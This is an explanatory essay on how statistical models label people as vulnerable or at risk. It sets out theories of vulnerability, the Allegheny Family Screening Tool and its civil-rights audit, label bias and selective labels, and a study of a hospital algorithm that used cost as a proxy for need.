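# How data systems decide who is vulnerable: labels, proxies and inferences in "at risk" classification

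## What does it mean to say that an algorithm produces vulnerability?

Many government agencies, hospitals, schools and social media companies use their records on millions of people to identify those they regard as vulnerable, "at risk" or "high risk". A child welfare office wants to know which families to visit, a health service which patients will get worse without help, and a platform which of its users are children. They usually use a statistical model, which is software that compares a person's data with data on people whose later history is recorded, and returns a score. Critics often object that these systems produce vulnerability rather than simply finding vulnerable people. "Produce" has two meanings in this objection, and evidence for one does not support the other.

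*A Population-Based Approach to Mapping Vulnerability to Diabetes* describes how researchers used data on people with type 2 diabetes to identify vulnerable people who don't have it. They ran a clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases together, on many social and behavioural variables for people with a diagnosis, and got a small set of typical profiles. Then they searched the population without diabetes for the people who matched those profiles most closely, and mapped where they lived. They compare this to a marketer studying existing customers to find new ones. A woman in Houston could be a match because her data resemble those of people with diabetes, even if she has no symptoms, has never met the researchers and has not asked for anything. Her street could then end up in a "vulnerable" neighbourhood.

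Whether she counts as a match depends on the researchers' choices. With other variables or a looser standard for matching, she might drop out and three of her neighbours might come in. It is hard to dispute that, in this sense, a data system creates a category and determines who is in it.

So far, though, nothing has happened to her, and her blood sugar is unchanged. If the city sends a free screening van to her street, the match may make her safer. If an insurer gets the map and raises prices there, the match leaves her poorer and more exposed than before. The claim that classification increases a person's real exposure to harm is causal, so supporting it requires comparing what happened to people in the category with what happened to similar people outside it.

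*Vulnerability* is a person's exposure to harm in a given situation. An *at-risk category* is a group of people whom a data system treats as likely to suffer or cause harm. A person can be in the category without being especially vulnerable, or be vulnerable without being in the category.

Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026), in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, discuss AI applications that tailor advice about alcohol, tobacco and drugs to each user. These applications represent a user from a deprived neighbourhood as a person with a risk profile, in which deprivation is one feature. The software can adjust its message to that feature, but it cannot change the neighbourhood, for example by closing an off-licence. Vulnerability is then treated as a set of personal attributes instead of a social condition, although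 the condition itself persists. They call this change "representational rather than ontological" because it affects only how vulnerability is described. Their argument is conceptual and includes four predictions that other researchers could test.

Classifying people as vulnerable can also make them more vulnerable, even when no computer is involved. Ethics committees and researchers long treated pregnant women as a vulnerable group and kept them out of clinical trials. As a result, doctors know too little about which treatments are safe in pregnancy, and a pregnant woman who falls ill faces a greater risk. Rogers, in *Vulnerability*, uses the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for this kind of exposure, which a protective policy creates or worsens.

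### Rival accounts of vulnerability

Whether a system can produce vulnerability also depends on what vulnerability is. Scholars disagree about who is vulnerable, though most would accept something like the common definition that *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) starts from: a raised risk of harm, or a reduced capacity to protect oneself from it.

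Research ethics first identified vulnerable people by listing groups. The 1979 Belmont Report, by a US national commission on research with human subjects, named racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and people in institutions. Later guidelines lengthened the list. Rogers cites a review of eleven of them that counted thirty-two characteristics marking a person as vulnerable, including being a woman, homeless, elderly or a refugee. Only three of the eleven defined the word. *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues, 2026), a study that grew out of a request to count children in family videos on YouTube, describes a similar approach in consumer protection law, which contrasts an average user with groups such as children and the elderly.

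A list suits a system that must answer yes or no, because the answer takes one lookup. But lists are crude. Some fifteen-year-olds can weigh up a research study and others cannot, yet a list classes them all as vulnerable. A list with thirty-two entries leaves out hardly anyone, so a researcher can no longer learn from a yes whom to protect or from what. The list approach treats vulnerability as a trait people already have, which a system can find or miss but never produce.

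The legal theorist Fineman (2021), in *Universality, Vulnerability, and Collective Responsibility*, rejects lists of vulnerable groups. She argues that everyone is always vulnerable because human bodies fail and people depend on others all their lives. Singling out some groups implies that the rest are invulnerable, and that invulnerability is normal and desirable. She objects to using the word "vulnerable" to set apart people who suffer particular injuries, but she does not deny that such injuries occur or that the state should remedy them. She had already granted in *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* (Fineman, 2017) that this universal condition affects people differently.

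Taken literally, Fineman's theory that everyone is vulnerable would make a classifier useless, because it would have to return yes for all 8 billion of us. Under the theory, a housing office could still predict who will face eviction within a year, provided that it called the result a risk of eviction and did not treat those people as a separate kind of citizen. Applying the theory would then mean examining the office itself, and why losing a job so quickly leads to losing a home.

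The bioethicist Luna, in *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, takes a middle position by proposing layers in place of labels. A layer is a disposition to suffer some harm when a particular condition triggers it, as a fragile glass breaks when dropped. Ranchordas and Beck, in *Vulnerability*, give the example of a single mother of four. Raising the children alone is one layer, low income and poor health add others, and these layers can trigger each other in a cascade. If her money problems ended, she would lose that layer but still be a single mother.

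A yes-or-no label describes vulnerability poorly because it leaves out what the person is vulnerable to, under what conditions, and for how long. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which is about chatbots that talk to people in distress, points out that someone who is doing fine in January may not be in March, after a divorce or a diagnosis. An assessment of a person's situation should lapse when the situation ends, but a category tends to stay on file. The paper still accepts lists of vulnerable groups in one case. The danger that a chatbot will shape a child's expectations of relationships often doesn't show in the conversation, so the child's age may be the only warning.

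Layers are also hard to use in practice. *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19* describes how a research team in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam asked local informants to help map vulnerability, but often got a list of groups instead. The team suspected that it had missed people as a result. A busy agency working from a database is even more likely to end up with such a list than researchers who were looking for layers.

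The philosopher Judith Butler holds that all embodied life is vulnerable, but argues that a vulnerability has to be "perceived and recognized" before it can make an ethical claim on anybody, and that a society's norms govern who gets that recognition. In *Violence, Mourning, Politics*, Butler asks whose lives count as lives. On this view, a system that classifies people as vulnerable or not is one of the places where recognition happens. Its "no" can matter more than its "yes", since a person outside the category may get no response however badly off they are. Official papers can work in the same way. In *Judith Butler on Rethinking Vulnerability, Violence, Resistance* (2020), Butler is not opposed to "vulnerability papers" that let more migrants cross borders, though being unable to get the papers does not make a migrant any safer.

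Recognition does not guarantee help, however. Wearing (2022) questions how Butler gets from the fact of shared vulnerability to a duty to reject violence and inequality, and why noticing that vulnerability should move anyone to act. Similarly, learning that a family has been flagged "high risk" does not by itself oblige or move a caseworker to help.

The definition of vulnerability as exposure in a given situation is closest to Luna's. The practical reason to prefer it is that exposure can rise and fall, so only this definition leaves open whether a classification made someone more vulnerable. If vulnerability is a fixed trait, or universal and constant, no system can increase it. If it consists in being recognised as vulnerable, the system produces it by definition.

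### From records to a flag

Anyone who builds such a system goes through much the same steps, and makes a choice at each.

The builders of a system start by choosing a population, usually the people on whom they have *administrative data*. These are records that agencies keep to run services, such as benefit payments or school attendance, and that are later reused for prediction. They leave out people who never deal with the agency and contain a lot of information about people who deal with it constantly.

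The builders then choose what to predict. They care about a *construct*, such as maltreatment, need or distress, which nobody can read directly from a record, so they choose a *label*, a recorded outcome that stands in for it. A hospital system might use the money spent on a patient as its label for how ill the patient is. Dockweiler and colleagues cite a well-known American case in which this label was misleading because health services spent less on disadvantaged patients than on others who were just as sick. A gap between label and construct that differs between groups is *label bias*. Child welfare data also have the problem of *selective labels*, where the outcome is recorded only for people about whom someone made an earlier decision. If nobody investigated a family, its file contains no finding of harm, even if harm occurred.

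Then the builders choose the input variables. Some are *proxy variables*, which carry information about something else, as benefit receipt does about poverty. Others are *inferred attributes*, traits or states that the person never stated but the system estimates from their behaviour. Dockweiler and colleagues cite experiments in which language models inferred people's location, income and sex from ordinary text, accurately and at far lower cost than human readers.

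Next, in training, the software adjusts the weight of each variable until past cases with the label tend to score higher than past cases without it. The standard measure of success is the *AUC*, the probability that the model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The agency can then score new people, as Allegheny County in Pennsylvania does when it receives calls about possible child maltreatment.

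A score is only a number until somebody sets a *threshold*, the cut-off above which the score puts a person in the at-risk category or triggers an action. Somebody also has to decide whether staff see a number, a colour or an instruction, and what they should do about it.

A system's flags can create records that later seem to confirm its classifications or are used to retrain it. This is called a *feedback loop*. Ranchordas and Beck describe how a biased algorithm may single out welfare recipients with low incomes, poor literacy and few digital skills for investigation. These people are also the most likely to make honest mistakes on a form, so investigators who look hard at them will find mistakes that seem to support the original suspicion.

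### When the outcome is rare

Even with a good label and clean data, most of the people in an at-risk category may not have the outcome if its *base rate*, the share of the population in which it really occurs, is low. In a population of 10,000 with a base rate of 2%, 200 people have the outcome and 9,800 do not. If the system catches 80% of the 200 and wrongly flags 10% of the 9,800, it flags 160 people who have the outcome and 980 who do not, so only about 14% of those flagged have it.

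| | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The 980 people who are flagged but do not have the outcome are *false positives*. The 40 who have the outcome but are not flagged are *false negatives*. Of the 1,140 people flagged, 160 (14%) have the outcome.

This is a reasonably good model. If the flag is treated as a score with only two values, its AUC is 0.85. A flagged person is seven times as likely to have the outcome as a person picked at random, and about thirty times as likely as an unflagged person. There are many false flags because far more people lack the outcome than have it. With the same error rates and a base rate of 20%, two-thirds of the flags would be correct and the AUC would be the same, so nobody can tell from the AUC alone how many flags are mistaken.

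A higher threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more true cases. Suppose a stricter cut-off lowers the false positive rate to 1% but catches only half of the true cases. The system now produces 100 true flags and 98 false ones, but it misses 100 people instead of 40. Which cut-off is better depends on what a flag leads to. The looser cut-off's 980 false flags waste some postage and cause a little worry if each leads to a letter offering a free blood test, but if each brings an investigator to the door, 980 families go through that needlessly.

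### The harm that was there already

One objection to saying that algorithms produce vulnerability is that the danger exists before any system classifies it. A child whose father beats her is in danger whether or not the county has a file on her. When the Houston researchers ran a second analysis over the whole population, the best predictors of diabetes were blood pressure, body mass and age, none of which an analyst made up. Drinking does more damage to poorer people than to richer people who drink the same amount, and it did so before anyone wrote software about it. On this view, a model may raise too many false alarms, but it detects danger rather than creating it, and without it the 160 people it caught would have to wait until somebody noticed.

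A child can be in danger whether or not a database labels them vulnerable. Rogers and colleagues make a related point when they warn against definitions so narrow that they miss people who need a response. Leaving someone out of the category is also a decision that can harm them. Critics who write as if a child would be safe without the database confuse producing the harm with producing the classification.

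The reply is less convincing about risk than about harm. Before anyone ran the model in the worked example, the best estimate of risk for any one of the 10,000 people was 2%. For those with a flag it is now 14%, though nothing about them has changed. The 14% is a frequency among people who resemble them on the variables the builders happened to measure. Other variables would put the same person in a different group, with a different number, so the model does not find a risk in a person as a doctor finds a tumour. The number is still not arbitrary, because it can be an accurate or inaccurate estimate of how often the outcome occurs in the group.

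How far a model "only finds" what is there therefore depends on whether anyone can check the outcome without relying on the system and its records. A blood test can establish whether someone has diabetes, regardless of what the map shows. Child maltreatment has no equivalent test, and the file usually records a decision that someone made about the family, often someone who worked for the agency that now wants the prediction.

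## How does one county turn a phone call into a risk score?

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents, makes its predictions from files of this kind. Since August 2016, its Department of Human Services has used a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to score children when someone reports a concern about them. The county has published much of the model's design and given its data to outside critics, so we can trace how a call becomes a score.

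The critics were the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), whose statistical work has been used by truth commissions and international tribunals. Their 2023 audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, describes an invented family with three children, aged 5, 10 and 15. Suppose a teacher phones to say that the youngest keeps coming to school hungry.

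### What a screener could already look up

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate any allegation of abuse or severe neglect, whatever a model predicts. For other reports, which mostly allege milder neglect, the law lets county staff either investigate ("screen in") or close the report ("screen out"). The teacher's call is one of these discretionary reports. Discretionary reports made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports the county received in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). A call screener typically spends 30 to 60 minutes on a report and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides.

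Screeners had plenty of information before the county introduced the model. The county's Data Warehouse links records from many public services, including child welfare, mental health care, the jail and public benefits. It held more than 640 million records on about a million people, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017). A screener could open the file of everyone named in a call, but reading them all might take hours (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018, *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*). The county also had no way to ensure that screeners weighed the records consistently, so a father's recent criminal record might decide one family's case but play no part in another's.

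Staff screened out 52% of discretionary reports between April 2010 and May 2016, according to the department's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). When researchers ran the model over past cases, they found that staff had screened out one in four of the children it would have marked for investigation. Staff had also investigated 48% of the lowest-scoring cases, and only 1% of those investigations led to foster care. Reviews of cases in which a child was seriously harmed found families that several callers had reported and staff had screened out each time, though each decision looked defensible on its own.

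Part of this evidence judges the screeners by the model's own scores, so it is weak unless those scores are accurate. Outcomes give the scores some support, since about half of the highest-scoring children whose families the county investigated were in foster care within two years. The developers also cite decades of research in which statistical predictions were generally more accurate than experts' predictions. They wanted to give screeners a consistent summary of records already available to them, and they say they never meant the model to replace the screener.

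### From records to a probability

The screener enters the people involved and clicks a button. The software then collects the county's records on the children, the parents, other people in the home and the alleged perpetrator. If the county has no information on any of them beyond details such as age and address, the software returns no score. This happened with about 10% of calls in early 2017.

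Version 1 of the model, in use until November 2018, was a logistic regression. This is a formula that multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. Each x is a variable, such as the number of earlier reports about the child, and each b is the weight given to that variable. The developers had about 800 variables and kept 71. The ACLU points out that the developers called their cut-off for keeping a variable "rather arbitrary".

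Version 2 uses LASSO, a regression method that penalises the total size of the weights, so that variables which add little get a weight of zero and drop out. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) report in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that they started with 451 variables and ended with 126. The penalty is a number λ multiplied by the sum of the absolute weights, so a larger λ leaves fewer variables. The ACLU reports that the developers took the largest λ whose AUC was within one standard error of the best, which means they were willing to give up a little accuracy for a shorter formula.

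The training data for Version 2 contained 32,224 records, and the test data contained another 13,577. Each record covers one child in one report made between 2010 and 2014, and the data include only reports that the county investigated. The variables kept in the model include how many months a parent spent in the county jail in the past year, whether Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) paid for the child's birth, and whether the call came in the morning.

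Several of the changes between versions had little to do with accuracy. Version 1 also predicted whether somebody would report the child again if staff screened the call out. The developers dropped this prediction because custody disputes can generate repeated calls about the same issue, and because Black children are most over-represented at the reporting stage. The developers also removed benefit records because the county's data no longer matched the data they had used to build the model. Version 1 had ignored the allegation on the grounds that the screener could judge it, but the developers added allegations to Version 2 because screeners asked for them and trusted the score more as a result.

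Version 2 has an AUC of 0.76. The developers first reported 0.77 to 0.78 for Version 1, then found that they had split siblings from the same report between the training and test data, which made the test too easy. The county's corrected figure for Version 1 is 0.70.

Both versions predict whether a court will remove a child from home, which is an event in the child protection system and may be a poor proxy for maltreatment. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

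### Why a score of 20 is a rank

The software converts each child's predicted probability of removal into a score from 1 to 20. To set the scale, the developers sorted the test records by predicted probability and cut the list into twenty equal groups. A new child's score is the number of the group their probability would fall into. A score of 20 therefore means that the child's predicted probability is as high as those of the top 5% of test records. It does not mean that removal is certain or 95% likely.

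In the test data, only about 55% of the children who received the highest score, 20, under Version 2 were in foster care within two years. The steps on the scale are also uneven. Two children who both score 19 can differ more in predicted risk than a child who scores 6 and one who scores 10. Chouldechova and colleagues, who point this out, say that choosing a 20-point scale "was not a principled decision".

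The comparison group is also old. Its records all date from before the end of 2014, when Pennsylvania widened the duty to report suspected abuse, which brought in more calls. So there is no reason to expect exactly 5% of today's children to score 20.

A rank suits a county that can investigate only a limited number of families and wants to start with the riskiest. But a screener deciding about one family also needs to know how likely the outcome is, and a display can show both. *Better Together?* (2025), which describes a field experiment with a similar tool, reproduces a screen that lists every child's score and charts how often children at each score go into foster care.

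### One label for three children

In the ACLU's example, the five-year-old scores 5, the ten-year-old 10 and the fifteen-year-old 18. The teacher phoned about the child with the lowest score, but the screener sees none of these numbers. The software takes the highest score in the household and applies a set of rules, which the county calls protocols. Vaithianathan and colleagues give the rules that came in with Version 2:

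| | Rule | What the screener sees | Default | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol | Highest score above 17, and a child aged 16 or under | A "high-risk" message with no number | Investigate, unless a supervisor overrides it in writing | 24% |
| Low-risk protocol | Highest score below 11, and every child at least 12 | A "low-risk" message with no number | Screen out | 4% |
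| Neither | All other reports | The highest score, on a bar from green to red | None | 72% |

The invented family meets the high-risk rule because of the eldest child. If that child had scored 17, the screener would have seen that score but no recommendation. The county later extended the low-risk rule to households where no score is above 12 and every child is at least seven.

The developers also tested how these rules would have worked on past reports. The high-risk rule flagged 23.8% of the reports in the test data, and in 47.6% of those a child was removed within two years (the figure is around 43% elsewhere in the same document). It caught 53.7% of the reports that ended in a removal. For every 1,000 reports, the rule would flag 238, of which about 113 preceded a removal and 125 did not. Another 98 removals would follow reports that were not flagged. About 21% of all the test reports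 ended in a removal. But the county had already chosen to investigate all of these reports, while the tool now scores every discretionary call with enough records, a group in which removal is less common.

The county scored the whole household because its staff had to assess every child on a report long before there was a model, and they did not mark "victims" consistently. If a parent is homeless or addicted, all the children suffer, but staff may mark only one as the victim. A screener who saw only that child's score could miss a brother or sister in greater danger.

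But the more children a household has, the higher its highest score tends to be. The scale is built so that 15% of the test records score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance of at least one such score would be 15% for a household with one child, 28% with two and 39% with three. Siblings share their parents' records, so the real chance rises less than this, but it still rises. Discretionary reports name 2.3 children on average (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*).

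It seems common for a high-risk label to come from a teenager. By 2019 staff were following the high-risk protocol in only about 61% of discretionary cases. The county attributed this partly to older children with long records, whose allegations did not "feel like abuse/neglect" to screeners. It replied that hospital data show a raised risk of serious injury, including self-harm, among these children, and suggested that services outside child protection might suit them better. That is a fair answer about the fifteen-year-old, but it does not help a screener who is deciding about a hungry five-year-old and cannot tell which child the label refers to.

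The ACLU and HRDAG then examined how household scoring affects Black families, using the county's records for 2010 to 2014 and a model they call Version 2.1, which was in use in July 2021. When they scored children one by one, Black and non-Black families received scores at similar rates, except for scores of 1 and 20. Under the household rules, 33% of Black households were classified as high risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households. A household counted as Black if the county had recorded at least one person on the report as Black.

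Larger families do not explain this gap, because Black households scored higher on average than non-Black households of the same size. The gap shows that a choice about display, which the developers made after fitting the model, changed who was in the at-risk category. It cannot alone show that the scores are wrong, since it could come from differences in danger to children, in how agencies have treated families, or both. The developers mostly reported the model's accuracy per child, although staff receive one result per household. When the auditors measured accuracy by household, they sometimes found a lower AUC and more false positives.

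### Equally accurate models that flag different families

Models that predict an outcome about equally well can still disagree about individuals, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. This happened when the developers built Version 2 and compared LASSO with random forest and XGBoost, two methods that combine hundreds of decision trees. The AUCs were 0.760, 0.763 and 0.758 respectively, but the three models put different families above the cut-off of 17 and flagged between 23.8% and 26.2% of reports. A family could be high risk under one model and get no recommendation under another, and the AUCs were too close to justify preferring either result.

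The developers chose LASSO partly because a high-risk flag raised the chance of removal by a similar factor for Black and non-Black children, and partly because a simple list of weights is easier to check and maintain. These fairness and administrative reasons are sensible, but they don't show which of the families in dispute is more dangerous for a child.

The ACLU and HRDAG found the same thing when they removed variables. They retrained the model without any juvenile-probation data, and the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. (Their starting figure is a little below the developers' 0.76, and their data differed slightly.) This means that in 1,000 pairs of a removed child and a child who stayed at home, the model would give the removed child the higher score in about two fewer pairs. Yet the share of families with a juvenile-probation history whom it marked as high risk fell by over 10%. Black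 children named as victims were almost three times as likely as white ones to be on probation at the time of the report or to have been on it before.

Accuracy therefore cannot settle whether a brother's old probation case should count against a family. That is a policy decision about whether a gain of two pairs in a thousand justifies the extra suspicion. The ACLU objects that the developers treated it as a technical matter and decided it without public debate.

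Mental health records raise the same issue. Three variables in Version 2.1 came from the county's behavioural health data, which cover mental health and addiction services. The auditors compared people whose records matched on every variable in the model except whether the alleged perpetrator had used these services. Those with that history scored zero to three points higher. A score of 18 triggers the high-risk protocol and a score of 17 does not, so three points can determine whether the protocol applies. The data come from public services, so they probably don't include therapy that a parent pays for privately. Removing these variables also changed the AUC by less than 0.01.

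This argument has two limits. First, the AUC averages over every possible pair of children, while the county acts mainly on the top scores, so a variable could improve those scores without changing the AUC much. The audit does not rule that out. Second, a variable removed from the model can still affect the decision, because the screener can open the jail or probation record and may give it more weight than the model did. Neither limit shows that the data alone determined the choice of variables.

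### Flags that do not expire

Some of the model's variables record whether a person has *ever* been in a particular system, such as the county jail or juvenile probation. The ACLU and HRDAG call them "ever in" variables. These are the shares of households in the 2010–2014 data with at least one member whom such a variable would mark:

| Anyone on the report who was ever … | Black households | Non-Black households |
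|---|---|---|
| on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

Somebody who spent one night in the county jail at nineteen is still flagged at forty, even if they were never convicted. The county stresses that a score is not permanent and changes with the underlying data. Pennsylvania also requires the county to delete old maltreatment reports, after a year and 120 days if investigators found nothing and after five years and 120 days if they confirmed the allegation. So an unfounded neglect report against a mother eventually drops out of the model, but her time in jail before the child was born does not.

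The benefits figures describe the county's data, but Versions 2 and 2.1 of the model left benefit records out. Version 1 used them, and according to the county, receiving benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. A flag that marks 97% of one group and 80% of the other also does little to tell families apart within either group. The ACLU's statement that parents who were ever eligible for benefits are "forever seen as riskier" is therefore too strong as a description of how the model scored them. The ACLU is right that the flag is permanent and that a family can do nothing to remove it.

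Retraining the model without any "ever in" variables again gave an AUC of 0.737 and somewhat narrowed the racial gap in recommendations. Among reports naming five or more people, the model with these variables recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of non-Black ones, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without them the gap was 15.6 points, so most of it had other causes.

### The county's answers and the federal inquiry

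*Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a 2021 ACLU survey by Samant, Horowitz and colleagues, found agencies in at least eleven states using predictive models in child welfare. It noted that the county and the developers were willing to share information. The county cooperated with the audit at first and handed over its data. The auditors asked it to comment on their findings in January 2023 and again in February, but had received no answer when they published.

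The department had answered earlier critics more readily. An older version of its page on the tool links to a detailed rebuttal of *Automating Inequality*, a 2018 book by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. The department's main public defence since the audit is its *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), a summary of work it commissioned from Stanford University. The summary reports smaller racial gaps in investigations and removals after the county began using the tool, but it does not mention the audit or explain why the model needs the variables that the auditors removed.

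In some of its older documents, the county says that race is not an input, though it acknowledges that other variables, such as criminal justice history, are correlated with race. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* lists race among the factors in the score, but the county seems to be right, since the published list of variables in Version 2 does not include race. The county also argues that people should judge the early models by "their improvement over previous practice". That is the right comparison for deciding whether to have a model at all, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two versions that predict equally well.

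The county's web page still presents the tool as in use. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the tool, describe Version 3 as the most recent model and date it to July 2019. The ACLU uses that name for a later model that was in use when it published in 2023, so the two evidently number the versions differently. According to the ACLU, this later model again included diagnoses of mental health and behavioural disorders. The auditors did not have its training data, so their figures for Version 2.1 may not apply to it, although they believe several of the same design choices remain.

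Those diagnoses matter because American law protects people with disabilities against discrimination. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that several people had filed civil rights complaints about the tool the previous autumn, and that US Justice Department lawyers had encouraged some of them (WESA, 2023). In March it reported that the department was investigating whether the county's use of the algorithm discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups. A county spokesman said the county was not aware of any complaints to the department and would not discuss the wider criticisms, according to Popular Science's *The DOJ is investigating an AI tool that could be hurting families*.

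One complaint concerns the Hackneys, a couple with disabilities whose eight-month-old daughter the authorities took into care. She had arrived at hospital severely dehydrated and malnourished, Youth Today reports. The parents and their lawyer believe the tool may have flagged them because of their disabilities. Her condition might well have led to an investigation without any score. The parents have no easy way to find out whether the score played a part, because the county shows scores only to call screeners and their supervisors.

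The lawyer told the ABA Journal (*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*) that the Justice Department formally opened its investigation in February. The department declined to comment and does not appear to have published a finding since. In July 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* still said only that the tool "was reportedly under legal scrutiny".

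## What does the label actually record?

The Allegheny model's label records whether a court removed a child, which is an imperfect measure of harm. Courts remove some children who were in little danger, and some children suffer harm that no court ever hears about. The AUC doesn't measure this mismatch, because it compares the model's scores only with removals.

### Perfect prediction of the wrong outcome

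Statisticians often write Y* for the construct, here whether a child suffers maltreatment, and Y for the label, here whether the file shows a removal. A model learns P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the label given the variables X. The agency wants P(Y* = 1 | X). Basic probability connects the two:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y* = 1 | X) · P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1, X) + P(Y* = 0 | X) · P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0, X)

The first product covers harmed children who got the label, and the second covers unharmed children who got it. If all harmed children have the same chance of getting the label, and all unharmed children share a lower chance, the model's probabilities are inaccurate but it still ranks children correctly by risk. If either chance differs between groups of children, the ranking can be wrong too.

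Suppose two groups of 1,000 children each include 100 who are maltreated. The agency never records maltreatment that did not happen, but it finds 80 of the cases in the first group and only 40 in the second. A model that predicts the agency's records perfectly has an AUC of 1. It flags 80 children in the first group and 40 in the second, so it misses 20 maltreated children in the first and 60 in the second. Its output makes the first group appear to be at twice the risk. More data and better software would not help, because the model already predicts the records without error.

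The label often records a person's decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a British medical school that wrote a program in the 1980s to sort its applications. The school used its old admission files as examples, so the label recorded whether staff had admitted an applicant, not whether the applicant would make a good doctor. The staff had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their choices.

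### Outcomes that nobody observed

Selective labels add a different problem, because some people have no recorded outcome. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, write this as Y = ZY*, where Y is the recorded outcome, Y* is the true outcome, and Z is 1 if the outcome is observed and 0 if it is not. When Z is 0, Y is 0 whatever the true outcome, so a recorded zero can mean either that no harm occurred or that the outcome was not observed.

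Suppose a county investigates 500 of 1,000 calls and 100 of the investigations end in a removal. The removal rate among investigated families is 20%. If the county had investigated the other 500 calls, anywhere from none to all of them might have ended in a removal, so the rate for all calls lies somewhere between 10% and 60%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption beyond the records. A model's accuracy on the 500 investigated families likewise doesn't establish its accuracy on all calls, and Liu and colleagues warn that such figures may overstate accuracy where it matters most.

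Analysts usually assume that the outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that among families with similar records, the ones staff investigated are no more or less dangerous than the ones they did not. Analysts can then give extra weight to investigated families who resemble the uninvestigated ones, and get a single estimate instead of a range. In child protection the assumption is doubtful because the screener hears things that never enter the database. If one teacher mentions a bruise and another doesn't, the screener may investigate only the first family, even though the two have identical records. A model trained on investigated families would then overstate the danger in the uninvestigated ones.

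### When cost stands for need

The best-documented case of label bias comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined commercial software that hospitals used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools like this to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

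The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but excluded race. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

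At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia. These comparisons test for label bias. If R is the score and Y* is actual illness, an unbiased score requires E[Y* | R, Black] = E[Y* | R, white], meaning that Black and white patients with the same score are equally ill on average. The researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

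The software accurately predicted its label, which was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost nearly the same, averaging $35,541 and $34,059 respectively in the top 5% of scores. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of them had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and how doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understates the illness of a group that gets less care.

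The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on three different labels. They compared the patients whom each model put in its top 3%:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
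| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles between the first row and the last, even though each model does best on its own label and tolerably on the other two. Accuracy alone could therefore make the choice of label seem unimportant. Doctors corrected little of this disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random.

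The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It also worked with the researchers to change only the model's label, from future cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients at the same score by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

But the illness count is also a label. A patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses and no blood tests, so if poor access to care hides illness as well as reducing bills, the true gap is wider than the measured one. Hospitals also assume that the sickest patients gain most from the programme, which this study did not test.

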